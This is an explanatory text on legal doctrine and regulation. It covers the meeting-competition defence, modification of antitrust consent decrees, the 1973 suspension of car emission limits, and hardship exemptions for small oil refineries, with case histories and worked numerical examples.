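A seller cannot defend a low price as a response to a rival's if it would have charged the same price anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Falls City Industries, Inc. v. Vanco Beverage, Inc.* (1983), a brewer in Louisville, Kentucky, charged Vanco, its wholesaler in Evansville, Indiana, more than its wholesaler in Henderson, Kentucky, less than 10 miles away. Vanco lost sales because people from Evansville drove across the state line for cheaper beer.

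The trial court rejected the brewer's defence. The brewer had created the price gap by raising its prices faster in Indiana than in Kentucky, rather than by cutting a price. It had followed other brewers' increases in Indiana to make more money, and it set one price for each state instead of responding to offers made to particular customers.

The Supreme Court held that none of this ruled out the defence. A seller can meet competition by keeping a price low while its other prices rise, even if it hopes to profit from doing so. It can use the defence to win new customers as well as keep old ones, and can set a price for a whole area if competition there makes that reasonable. But it must show that the lower price was a genuine response to what it reasonably believed was "a situation of competitive necessity". The trial court had not considered whether the brewer kept its Kentucky price low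 because of rivals' prices in Kentucky, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

*Falls City* thus requires a seller to prove why it charged the lower price as well as what it believed about the rival. Records from the time of the decision are the natural evidence for both. If the brewer's managers had never looked at what other brewers charged in Kentucky, they could hardly have been responding to it.

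### Three prices for the same milk

Suppose the dairy from the earlier examples sells milk to a supermarket and to several corner shops for $1 a litre. A rival offers the supermarket milk at 90 cents, and the supermarket shows the dairy the written offer. The dairy can cut the supermarket's price to 90 cents and keep charging the shops $1. If it cuts the supermarket's price to 85 cents, it loses the defence, because it knows that 90 cents would have matched the rival. It would then have to offer the shops 85 cents too, or find another defence, such as proof that the supermarket costs 15 cents a litre less to supply.

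The supermarket may refuse to show the dairy the rival's offer. If the dairy asks other customers, and two say that the same rival has just offered them milk at 85 cents, it can probably offer the supermarket 85 cents and keep the defence, even if the rival's offer to the supermarket turns out to have been 90 cents. The dairy would probably lose the defence if it cut the price on the supermarket's word alone.

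Now suppose the dairy had been charging the supermarket 90 cents for years before the rival arrived. The two prices match, but the dairy did not set its price in response to the rival. To use the defence, it would need to show that without the rival it would have since raised its price to the supermarket.

### Southern Glazer's

A recent case might have tested these rules but ended without a ruling on them. In December 2024 the FTC sued Southern Glazer's, the largest US distributor of wine and spirits. Law360's *FTC Reaches 'Agreement In Principle' With Southern Glazer's* called the suit the agency's first Robinson-Patman case in decades. The FTC alleged that the company gave chains such as Walmart and Kroger discounts it did not make available to small shops, some only a few blocks away.

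In March 2026 Southern Glazer's asked a judge for access to documents from its competitors (Wilts, 2026, *Southern Glazer's previews defense at hearing on US FTC's Robinson-Patman case*). A court can order rivals to hand over evidence that a company could not safely ask them for itself, but only after someone sues. These documents may show what a rival was charging, but not what the company believed when it set its own price.

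The two sides settled on 2 October 2026 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The main dispute seems to have been about costs rather than rivals. Durbin (2026) reported in *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's over claim it discriminated against smaller alcohol* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, believed the company could justify most of the price differences by what it cost to supply each retailer. *Staley*, *Gypsum*, *A&P* and *Falls City* therefore remain the main guides to the meeting-competition defence.

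The proposed order still needed a judge's approval as of early October. It covers most of Southern Glazer's sales to its five largest chain customers in 26 states and would last six years. Shanken News Daily's *Southern Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026) explained that if the company charges a nearby independent shop significantly more than a chain for the same product, it can resolve the matter by paying the shop 1.5 times the difference. A shop that paid a total of $6,000 more over a year of purchases would get $9,000. Southern Glazer's could keep charging different prices if it compensated the shops, much as NIPSCO could stop buying coal if it paid the mine's owners.

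## Lifting a consent decree because the market changed

Some consent decrees, unlike the order proposed for Southern Glazer's, have no end date, so a company may still be bound by one decades later while many of its rivals are not. To get out of it, the company has to ask the court to change the decree. If it simply stopped complying and paid compensation, as NIPSCO could, it would be in contempt of court. Courts have judged such requests by a strict test from a 1932 case about meatpackers and a more lenient one from a 1992 case about a jail.

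### The meatpackers and the chain stores

In February 1920 the US government sued the five leading American meatpackers, Swift, Armour, Wilson, Morris and Cudahy, for running a monopoly. It alleged that they had divided up the supply of livestock and taken control of stockyards and the railroads that served them. They were also moving into foods that competed with meat. They owned refrigerated rail cars and branch warehouses, so they could distribute fish or canned fruit at almost no extra cost. Where this advantage was not enough, the government said, they cut their prices until smaller sellers gave up.

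The packers denied the charges but accepted a consent decree the same month. It broke up their combination and barred each of them from selling meat directly to the public and from dealing in 114 foods, mostly fish, vegetables, fruit and groceries. These bans had no end date and applied to each company even when it acted alone.

The packers and their allies spent most of the 1920s trying to get the decree thrown out. When that failed, Swift and Armour argued in April 1930 that the market had changed. They said that the packers now competed with one another and that grocery chains had become rich and powerful. The trial court let the packers back into wholesale groceries but kept the other bans. The government and two associations of wholesale grocers appealed.

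In *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the full ban by four votes to two. Justice Cardozo, writing for the majority, had no doubt that a court could change a decree the parties had agreed to, because a decree governing future conduct was a court order rather than a contract. A court could do so if changing circumstances made the decree "an instrument of wrong".

Cardozo then checked whether the government's two reasons for the grocery ban still applied. The packers could still distribute groceries cheaply, and had cited this as a reason to lift the ban. Nobody knew whether they would start another price war, but they were still big enough to win one. In 1929 they sold more than $2.5 billion worth of goods, about six times as much as their 13 chief competitors combined.

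The rise of the chain stores did not remove either danger. Few chains produced their own food, and they already bought their meat from the packers. If the packers could sell them groceries as well, other wholesalers, whom the ban was meant to protect, would be at a disadvantage.

Cardozo asked whether "dangers, once substantial, have become attenuated to a shadow", and required "a clear showing of grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". He accepted that the packers would be better off without the ban, but they had given up groceries "with their eyes open", and their hardship was neither extreme nor unexpected enough to count as oppression.

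The packers did have good evidence that they were falling behind. In his dissent, Justice Butler compared their earnings with those of 15 competitors and found the packers' earnings lower in every year from 1920 to 1929. In 1929 the packers earned 4.55% on their net worth and the competitors 14.02%. One of the five packers had sold out to Armour, and another had gone bankrupt and reorganised. Butler thought that cheaper distribution would lower prices for shoppers, and that the government could ask for the ban again if the packers abused their freedom.

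Butler's argument is persuasive as economics, since the wholesalers mostly feared a more efficient competitor. Cardozo answered that the Court was not deciding whether the ban had been wise. The packers could have fought it in 1920 but chose to settle.

The meatpackers later asked again for relief from the decree and lost, and the Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1961). Courts had cited the 1932 test in more than 100 decisions by 1960, according to a 1997 law review article by Goldfarb.

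### A jail that was too small

The softer test comes from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992, reproduced on FindLaw). In 1979 officials in Boston settled a lawsuit over terrible jail conditions by agreeing to build a new jail with 309 single cells. They expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and in 1985 the court approved a larger jail. In 1989, with the building still unfinished, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge applied the "grievous wrong" test and refused.

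The Supreme Court told the judge to reconsider. It attributed Cardozo's strict language to the facts of that case, in which the packers were as able to manipulate the grocery market in 1930 as in 1920. For decrees that reform public institutions, the party seeking relief must prove a significant change in facts or law. The court then considers whether the proposed modification is "suitably tailored" to that change.

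A court may modify a consent decree if a change in facts makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it would harm the public. A court will not modify a decree merely because it is "no longer convenient to live with". The modification must also be tailored to the change in facts, so a party can't use a real problem to escape the rest of its promise. A sheriff with 50 more inmates than cells might get permission to put two inmates in each of 50 cells, but not to abandon single cells altogether.

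The inmates wanted the Court to allow changes only for events that were "unforeseen and unforeseeable". The Court refused, because nobody can anticipate everything during the life of a decree. But it added that a party ordinarily cannot rely on events that "actually were anticipated" when it signed. If a party clearly expected conditions to make compliance harder and signed anyway, it has a heavy burden to convince the court that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply, and should still be released.

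This rule could defeat many claims about competition, since companies usually expect their rivals to compete. Suppose the dairy had settled a lawsuit by accepting a decree that required glass bottles, after its managers read that a carton seller planned to open nearby. The dairy could have asked for a clause to cover that possibility, or refused to settle. Instead it accepted the decree to end the lawsuit, and it would now be asking a court to remove a burden it had expected when it signed.

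Contract law is stricter on this point, because a risk that was merely foreseeable at signing can defeat a plea of impracticability. Under *Rufo*, the question is what the party actually anticipated. Internal forecasts and board minutes are therefore important evidence, but the test also favours a company that never looked ahead over one that did. Justice Stevens, in dissent, would also have counted reasonably foreseeable changes against the party, which would reduce that advantage.

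It was unclear whether the Boston officials had foreseen the increase in prisoners. Their 1979 plan predicted fewer prisoners, and in 1985 the court called the increase "unanticipated", but in 1990 the trial judge called the overcrowding "neither new nor unforeseen". The Supreme Court left the question to the trial judge.

Justice O'Connor agreed with the result and wrote separately that an obligation might become unfair if it cost far more than anyone had anticipated. A company could make the same argument, but it could expect less latitude than the sheriff received, because the Court told judges to give weight to local officials' views on how to modify a decree partly out of respect for state and local government.

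### Kodak and foreign film

Goldfarb found that only two courts had considered whether *Rufo* applied to antitrust decrees, and both had decided that it did. One was the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, in *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co.* (1995).

Kodak was subject to two decrees. The first came in 1921, after a court found that Kodak monopolised cameras, film and photo developing. Among other things, it stopped Kodak from making film for shops to sell under their own brand names. The second came in 1954, when Kodak sold about 90% of the colour film in the US and included developing in the price, which also gave it about 90% of the developing business. That decree made Kodak share its developing technology and banned it from selling film and developing as a package.

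The government argued that Kodak had to show that the decrees had fully achieved their purposes, citing a 1968 Supreme Court ruling that a court may not relax an antitrust decree for the defendant's benefit until it has achieved them. Kodak argued for the *Rufo* standard. The Second Circuit drew on both rulings and approved a test that required Kodak to prove that it no longer had market power (the power to keep prices above the competitive level) and that ending the decrees would benefit consumers.

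After a nine-day hearing, the trial judge found that Kodak had proved both. Kodak still sold 67% of the film in the US, but only 36% worldwide, compared with Fuji's 34%. Foreign manufacturers made film of similar quality, already supplied a third of the US market, and had spare capacity to send more if Kodak raised its prices. Kodak's economist estimated that a 5% price rise would reduce its sales by 10%. In large discount stores, the price gap between Kodak film and its rivals' had shrunk from 6.3% to less than 1% in five years.

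The government had a good reply to the economist's estimate. Customers' readiness to leave when the price rises may show that competition is keeping the price down, or that a monopolist has already raised it as far as it profitably can. Suppose a company sells 100 rolls of film at $4 each, and each extra roll costs it $2 to make. It earns $200 before fixed costs. If it charges $4.20 and loses 10% of its sales, it earns $198. The company therefore has no reason to raise its price, even though it already charges twice what an extra roll costs.

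The Second Circuit answered that Kodak needed a wide margin to pay for research and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and that rival film was an excellent substitute, not a poor one made attractive only by Kodak's high prices. It also relied on the small price gap between brands. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fuji set its prices by undercutting Kodak's, so both companies' prices could have been high. The spare foreign capacity is more convincing, because it meant Kodak's rivals could take its customers.

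The appeals court acknowledged that another judge might have weighed the evidence differently, but upheld the decision to end both decrees. The Justice Department did not appeal to the Supreme Court, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Ends Longstanding Restraints Against Kodak*. Kodak's spokesman welcomed more flexibility to compete, but the company had won by proving that competition already protected film buyers.

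### How the FTC reopens its own orders

A company that wants an FTC order lifted or changed applies to the FTC. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(b), the agency must reopen the order if the company makes a "satisfactory showing" that the law or the facts have changed enough to call for a different order. The change must make the order unnecessary, unfair, or harmful to competition. The FTC may also reopen an order in the public interest. Reopening does not guarantee a modification, and the company has the burden of proof throughout.

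*Requests to reopen* (16 CFR 2.51, 2024) sets out the FTC's procedure. The company must submit sworn statements with specific facts, and general assertions are not enough. The public normally has 30 days to comment, and the FTC is supposed to decide within 120 days of the request.

Companies that asked the FTC to change an order in the public interest once had to show an "affirmative need" for the change, which the agency had read as a need for relief from competitive burdens. The FTC (2000) dropped that phrase to make clear that companies did not have to prove competitive injury. They still had to show, with reliable evidence, that the change would serve the public.

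In a 2017 petition, the retailer Sears argued that the burdens of a 2009 order "significantly disadvantage" it against rivals. Before the order, Sears had paid customers $10 to install software that, according to the FTC, tracked nearly everything they did online, including in secure sessions on other websites. The order required Sears to give prominent notice and get express consent before customers installed any tracking software. It also covered phone apps, even one that only remembered what was in a shopper's basket.

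The FTC granted Sears's request in its *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* of February 2018. It found that neither side had anticipated how important apps would become to retailers, although Apple's and Android's app stores were already a year old when the FTC issued the 2009 order. Sears had to interrupt customers with warnings that its competitors did not have to give. The warnings did not help customers, who expected a shopping app to remember their basket.

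The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, objected that Sears had not proved that the warnings drove away any customers. The FTC replied that such proof was not necessarily required. This was a generous way to treat a claim about falling behind competitors, but consumers lost little protection. The change exempted only software that tracked its own settings, whether it was working properly, and how people used it. Sears still needed consent to track what customers did in other apps.

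The FTC made a similarly limited change for the toy retailer Toys "R" Us, which had used its market power to make manufacturers withhold toys from discount clubs. The FTC explained that by 2014 Walmart had overtaken Toys "R" Us and Target had caught up with it. The FTC (2014) lifted the restrictions that depended on the retailer's market power but kept the ban on organising collusion among suppliers, which is illegal even without such power.

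Northrop Grumman's recent request to lift an FTC order had a mixed result. The company makes missiles, and in 2018 it bought a supplier of rocket motors that other missile makers needed. The order required it to supply those competitors without discrimination. In its petition, Northrop Grumman (2026) argued that eight new motor suppliers had entered the market and that the order slowed its production. Lockheed Martin, a rival missile maker, told Breaking Defense (2026) that lifting the order would limit access to affordable motors.

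In November the FTC narrowed the order to large motors, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors* (2026). Northrop had said that recent missile competitions focused on smaller motors, so its evidence of new competition was probably weakest for large ones.

### What the successful companies proved

The meatpackers lost their bid for relief even though they earned about a third as much on their net worth as their competitors, because the wholesale grocers their decree protected were still exposed to them. Kodak won, despite selling two-thirds of the film in the US, because the film buyers its decree protected could turn to Fuji. Sears won partly because it was at a competitive disadvantage, but it got relief only where its warnings were no longer useful to customers.

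A rival can also make the original danger worse. If a court had ordered the dairy to use glass to reduce litter, a new competitor selling milk in cartons would add to the litter, so the reason for the order would remain. The dairy's best argument would be that the order no longer achieved anything because customers would buy the rival's cartons anyway. The Second Circuit accepted that a court may end a decree that experience has shown to be badly suited to its purpose.

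To make that argument, the dairy would have to prove how many customers it would lose by keeping glass. If it sells a million one-litre bottles a year and would lose a fifth of those sales, the order still prevents the use of 800,000 cartons a year. If it would lose nearly all of those sales, the order prevents the use of almost none.

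## Carmakers and the 1975 emission limits

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that clean car exhaust. The companies settled with a consent decree that barred them from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, called the result an information vacuum. At the end of 1970, to speed up emission cuts, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the law had allowed for 1970 cars. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

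Carmakers called the 1975 emission limits technically impossible and economically disastrous, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Claims like the carmakers' are hard to judge under a technology-forcing law because the legislature expected companies to be unable to comply at first.

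### Four conditions for an extra year

Congress let the EPA's administrator suspend the limits for one year. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, quoted the four findings that the administrator had to make first:

1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
2. The companies had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits.
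3. The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information available to the administrator had indicated that the technology was available.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. In May the administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all, mainly because they had not established that the technology was unavailable. The four American companies took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington.

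### A prediction based on three cars

The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and nobody had driven it 50,000 miles. Even that result depended on leaving out some high readings, which the EPA blamed on engine faults. But Ruckelshaus thought that catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases, would probably be good enough by 1975.

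The EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor", which allowed for the effects of age. The EPA's average factor for Fords was 0.80, which meant that emissions would fall as the car aged, and the EPA never explained why they would. With that factor, a car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles and pass. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would put the same car at 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit.

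GM had done little testing of the type of converter that the EPA thought best. The agency therefore took a GM car with no converter and calculated what the car would emit if fitted with a converter that other companies had tested, mostly on Fords. The agency based its whole prediction on one Ford, one Chrysler and this hypothetical GM car, whereas the Academy had used 55 vehicles to work out its recommendations. The EPA also assumed that owners would pay for the maintenance needed to keep emissions low, and it gave no margin of error.

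### How the burden of proof moved

The companies argued that technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied. Leventhal rejected this because carmakers could keep improving their designs during the two years it took to prepare for production. The EPA could therefore base its decision on what they would probably achieve by then.

The companies had the burden of proof at first because they held the test data. They met it by showing that no car had stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles. The EPA relied on its prediction to outweigh those tests, so it then had to give good reasons to believe the prediction was reliable. Leventhal put this burden on the agency because it had devised the prediction method, and because it is hard for a company to prove that nobody will get the technology to work in time.

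Ruckelshaus had also argued that the companies' evidence was too thin, regardless of whether the EPA's method was sound. Leventhal thought this came close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The companies had handed over all the available data, and they only had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable. On this record they had done so. But the court could not order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had not yet ruled on good faith or the public interest. In February 1973 it sent the case back to him and gave him 60 days.

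Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but did not think judges should assess "dynamometer extrapolations, deterioration factor adjustments, and the like". He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its method before it decided. Later events partly supported his view. The EPA showed the companies a new method that March, and their criticism led it to drop or change many of the disputed features.

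### Which mistake would be worse

George Allen, an EPA official, had argued during the hearings that refusing to suspend the limits was safer. The EPA could still relax them later if nobody could comply, but if it suspended them and the technology turned out to be ready, it would be too late to restore them.

Leventhal thought that relaxing the limits late would do serious harm, above all to the company that had tried hardest to comply. On the evidence from 1972, Ford was ahead of GM. If Ford equipped its factories to meet the limits and GM failed, the government would not shut GM down, since about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars. It would probably relax the limits to a level that GM could reach. Ford, already equipped for the stricter limits, would then be selling cars that accelerated less well, used more fuel and were more likely to stall than GM's, and Leventhal saw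 no remedy for that disadvantage.

A mistaken refusal could also cut production and eliminate jobs. It might even make the air dirtier for a time, if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones. A mistaken suspension seemed likely to do little harm. Under existing rules, 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, and the Academy expected one more year at that level to have a small effect.

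Leventhal gave no figures for the two mistakes, but a hypothetical example shows why their relative costs matter. Suppose a mistaken refusal to suspend the limits would cost $10 billion and a mistaken suspension $1 billion. The EPA should then refuse only if it is at least 91% sure that the companies can comply, because at that point a 9% chance of losing $10 billion roughly equals a 91% chance of losing $1 billion. If the costs were reversed, it should refuse even if it thought the companies had only a 10% chance of complying.

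Leventhal was less sympathetic to complaints about consumer choice, because the law allowed the limits to reduce the range of models and engines as long as carmakers could still meet the basic demand for new cars. International Harvester had a better argument about its light trucks, which needed powerful engines to haul loads and could not meet the limits. Leventhal ruled that the limits did not cover any company's light trucks, partly because exempting International Harvester alone would have given it an advantage over rivals that had paid for emission controls. Individual refineries, by contrast, can now seek their own exemptions from fuel rules.

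### The suspension

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973, in a ruling reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). The technology had improved quickly. Of the six GM test cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two came close. Using a more cautious method, the EPA now estimated that GM could meet the limits with at least 93% of the cars it sold, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. The industry-wide figure was 66%, which Ruckelshaus considered too low to meet basic demand.

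GM had overtaken Ford, at least by this measure, so Leventhal's account of which company a late relaxation would hurt was out of date two months after the ruling. His argument still applied, but GM was now the company at risk.

Ruckelshaus worried most about production. The industry would have to fit converters to about ten million cars in one year, and nobody had mass-produced them before. He said he might have discounted the warnings from carmakers, who had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture". But a manufacturer of converter parts gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and another agreed less emphatically. Their testimony carried weight because both companies would lose sales if the limits were delayed.

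He also set interim limits for 1975, and most models could meet the national ones without a converter. He set stricter limits for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so that every carmaker would gain some experience with converters.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
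| National interim limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus found it hardest to decide whether Chrysler had acted in good faith. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Engelhard's converters had done best in Chrysler's own tests, but in September 1972 Chrysler chose another supplier, whose version it had never tried in a car. Ruckelshaus found that price was a dominant influence on the choice, although it saved only about $5 a car. Engelhard suspected that Chrysler was also punishing it for testifying to the EPA that spring. Ruckelshaus could neither confirm nor rule out that suspicion.

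Ruckelshaus concluded that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save money, but accepted its good faith "with serious reservations". A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put large numbers of innocent employees out of work. The good-faith condition was supposed to deny relief to companies that had caused their own hardship, but the only penalty was so severe that he was reluctant to use it. A smaller company with the same record might have been denied relief.

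### Was it impossible?

Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) report in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* that almost all carmakers fitted converters to 1975 models, and that emission rules had only a minor effect on total car sales. One GM division had made ten million converters by July 1976, according to The Henry Ford's *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*. The fears about production therefore look exaggerated, although the interim limits left more room for converters that worked badly.

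No one knows whether the industry could have met the original limits in 1975, because the suspension meant it did not have to try. Honda's new engine met them "with ease", so a compliant car was possible, but Ruckelshaus estimated that other manufacturers would need well over five years to convert their factories to it. He thought large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the American companies had begun work on other engines early in 1971. He did not call their failure to do so bad faith, since he had the benefit of hindsight, but it made them partly responsible for the shortage of time.

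Chrysler may well have been unable to meet the limits, but GM could have met them with nearly all its cars. Chrysler's inability would probably not have counted as impossibility in contract law, where the New Jersey sign company lost because other shops could do the work. The Clean Air Act was more lenient because the question under it was whether the country would have enough cars.

The industry's cost forecasts were also unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that carmakers tended to overestimate the cost of new emission standards, while regulators tended to underestimate it by a smaller margin.

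After the one-year suspension, Congress delayed the limits in 1974 and again in 1977, both times at the industry's request, according to EPA's *Milestones*. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, though about a third of gasoline cars got two-year waivers from the carbon monoxide limit. Leventhal had called the environmental harm modest because he expected a single suspension to make the 1976 deadline easier to enforce. Congress decided on the later delays, in a decade of oil shocks, but a court or regulator comparing the harm from wrongly granting an extension with the harm from wrongly denying one should allow for the chance that one extension will lead to another.

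### Union Electric and the state plans

The same 1970 amendments treated power plants and factories more harshly. Each state had to write a plan to meet national air standards, within three years for those protecting health, and the EPA had to approve any plan that met eight criteria. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide from three coal-fired plants that Union Electric ran around St. Louis. Instead of challenging the plan within the 30 days allowed, the company obtained one-year exemptions from state and local agencies. Two of these had run out when the EPA warned the company in 1974 that it was breaking the limits. Union Electric then asked a court to review the EPA's approval of the plan, arguing that new economic and technical difficulties had made compliance impossible.

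In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge. None of the eight criteria concerned feasibility, so the EPA could not refuse a plan as infeasible and a court could not overturn the approval for that reason. A state was free to risk losing an industry for the sake of cleaner air. Congress had known that some plans would look infeasible, and the Senate committee had written that polluters "either should meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

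The two cases differ because Congress told the EPA to consider whether technology was available for cars, but gave it no such instruction for state plans. There was also a practical reason not to hear Union Electric's claim in this form. If the company had won, the court would have set aside limits Missouri had chosen, whereas an exemption for one plant leaves the rest of the plan in force.

Union Electric could still plead infeasibility by asking Missouri for another exemption, and perhaps by going to the state courts if the state refused. The governor could also ask the EPA for a postponement, and the EPA could consider feasibility when it set a polluter's compliance deadline. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a company could also use infeasibility as a defence if the EPA took it to court for breaking the limits.

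## Small refineries and the cost of compliance

The 1975 suspension gave every carmaker an extra year, whether or not it needed one. A hardship exemption excuses a single company from a rule that would cost it too much, so the agency has to judge that company's circumstances. The EPA has been deciding such exemptions for small oil refineries since 2011 and has repeatedly changed what the refineries must prove.

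### How the fuel credits work

Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and expanded it in 2007. It requires companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel to get a set amount of renewable fuel, mostly corn ethanol, into the fuel supply. They show compliance by giving the EPA tradable credits called Renewable Identification Numbers. Each gallon of ethanol comes with one credit. Refiners that blend ethanol into their gasoline keep the credits, and those that don't can buy them.

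Suppose a refinery makes 500 million gallons of gasoline and diesel a year, and the EPA sets the renewable share at 10%. The refinery needs 50 million credits. At $1 each, they cost $50 million, or 10 cents per gallon.

A refinery counts as small if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. The size of its owner does not matter, and the EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) notes that large multinational companies own many small refineries. Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011. After that, each could petition for an extension because of "disproportionate economic hardship", a phrase Congress did not define. The EPA must consult the Department of Energy and consider the department's study of the question, along with "other economic factors".

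The U.S. Department of Energy first concluded, in 2009, that no extension was needed, because refineries could buy credits in a competitive market. Congress told it to reconsider and seek the refineries' input. For its *Small Refinery Exemption Study* (2011), the department surveyed 59 refineries and got 18 usable replies. Some large owners declined to answer because they did not think they faced disproportionate hardship. The department recommended extensions for 13 of the 18, although the EPA now puts the number at 14.

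### Scoring a refinery

The department scores each refinery on two indices. The first, "disproportionate impacts", measures how disadvantaged a refinery is compared with the rest of the industry. The last column shows scores for a hypothetical refinery.

| What the department looks at | 0 points | 5 points | 10 points | Invented refinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | BB− or better | Lower B ratings | C, or heavy debt | 5 |
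| Business besides refining and marketing | Some | | None | 10 |
| Gasoline in its state that contains ethanol | 75% or more | 25–75% | Under 25% | 0 |
| Diesel as a share of its output | Below the industry average (about 32%) | Average to 40% | Over 40% | 5 |
| State rules that hinder compliance | None | Some | Exceptional | 0 |
| Three-year refining margin | Above average | Positive but below average | Negative | 5 |
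| Its own gasoline that it blends with ethanol | 75% or more | 25–75% | Under 25% | 5 |
| Fuel pipelines that reach its market | None | One | Several | 5 |

Diesel counts against a refinery because less renewable fuel can be blended into it than into gasoline. A refinery in a market without pipelines scores zero because it has few competitors and can charge more.

The invented refinery has 35 of 80 possible points. The department converts this to a scale of 0 to 5, which gives 35 ÷ 80 × 5, or about 2.2. The threshold is 1, so four scores of 5 are enough to pass, since they total 20 points and convert to 1.25.

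The second index, "viability", has three yes-or-no questions worth 10 points each. Would the cost of compliance stop the refinery from becoming more efficient? Has a one-off event, such as an accident, recently weakened it? Is compliance likely to make it shut down? A single yes gives 10 ÷ 30 × 5, or about 1.7, which also passes.

At first, a refinery had to pass both indices to get any relief. In December 2015, members of Congress directed the department to recommend a 50% exemption for a refinery that passed only one. The hypothetical refinery scores 2.2 for impacts. If all three answers are no, it scores zero for viability and would get a 50% exemption, so it would need 25 million credits instead of 50 million. If a fire had closed it for two months and left it short of money for credits, it would probably get a full exemption.

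Roughly, the first index measures whether a refinery is falling behind, and the second measures whether compliance threatens its future. The 2015 directive therefore allowed half an exemption for a refinery that was only falling behind. The members of Congress wrote that a refinery could suffer disproportionate hardship even if it earned enough to pay for its credits. In 2017 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, likewise ruled that the EPA could not require a refinery to show that its survival was threatened.

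The test is easy to pass on paper, and some of it depends on the refinery's own account. The shutdown question, for example, covers refineries "indicating that compliance may lead to such an outcome". In the nuclear waste case, Robinson gave no weight to a similar warning from the company's owner. The impacts index is also a poor guide to whether credits caused the hardship, because none of its eight measures includes the price of credits. The invented refinery would score 2.2 whether a credit cost one cent or two dollars. The department had drafted a ninth measure for whether a refinery made or lost money on credits, but left it out in 2011 because the survey answers were inconsistent. The EPA now lists that measure among the factors in the score.

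### Who really pays for the credits

In April and June 2022, the EPA denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries on the theory that credits cost refineries nothing in the end.

A refinery that buys credits pays no more for them than one that earns them by blending ethanol. Suppose a blender buys a gallon of ethanol for $2 and gets a $1 credit with it. If competition forces the blender to sell the ethanol in its gasoline for only $1, the credit has cost it $1, the same as on the open market. The EPA's studies from 2015 onwards found this pattern in price data.

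Second, refineries recover the cost from their customers. If every refinery supplying a market has to spend 10 cents a gallon on credits, the wholesale price rises by about 10 cents. A refinery that spends $50 million on credits then gets $50 million back through higher prices. An exempt refinery that sells at the same price keeps the $50 million, so the exemption adds to its profit rather than offsetting a loss.

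The national evidence mostly supports the EPA. Some studies found that refiners recover slightly less than the full cost of compliance, but the agency considers the gap too small to amount to disproportionate hardship. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in a separate case that the EPA's theory was "generally true" for the fuel market as a whole.

It is harder to show that the theory holds for a particular refinery. The EPA would need frequent, often daily, prices for fuel and credits from the refinery and all its competitors, and much of that information does not exist in the markets where small refineries operate. The price increase also depends on who else sells there. If the refinery's main competitor is exempt, that competitor could keep its price down to win customers, and the refinery might recover little.

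Small refineries also cited a November 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, as evidence that they pay more for credits than large refineries do. The office asked the EPA to reassess its conclusion that small refineries recover their costs. According to Oil & Energy, the EPA refused because it thought the price differences were too small to matter.

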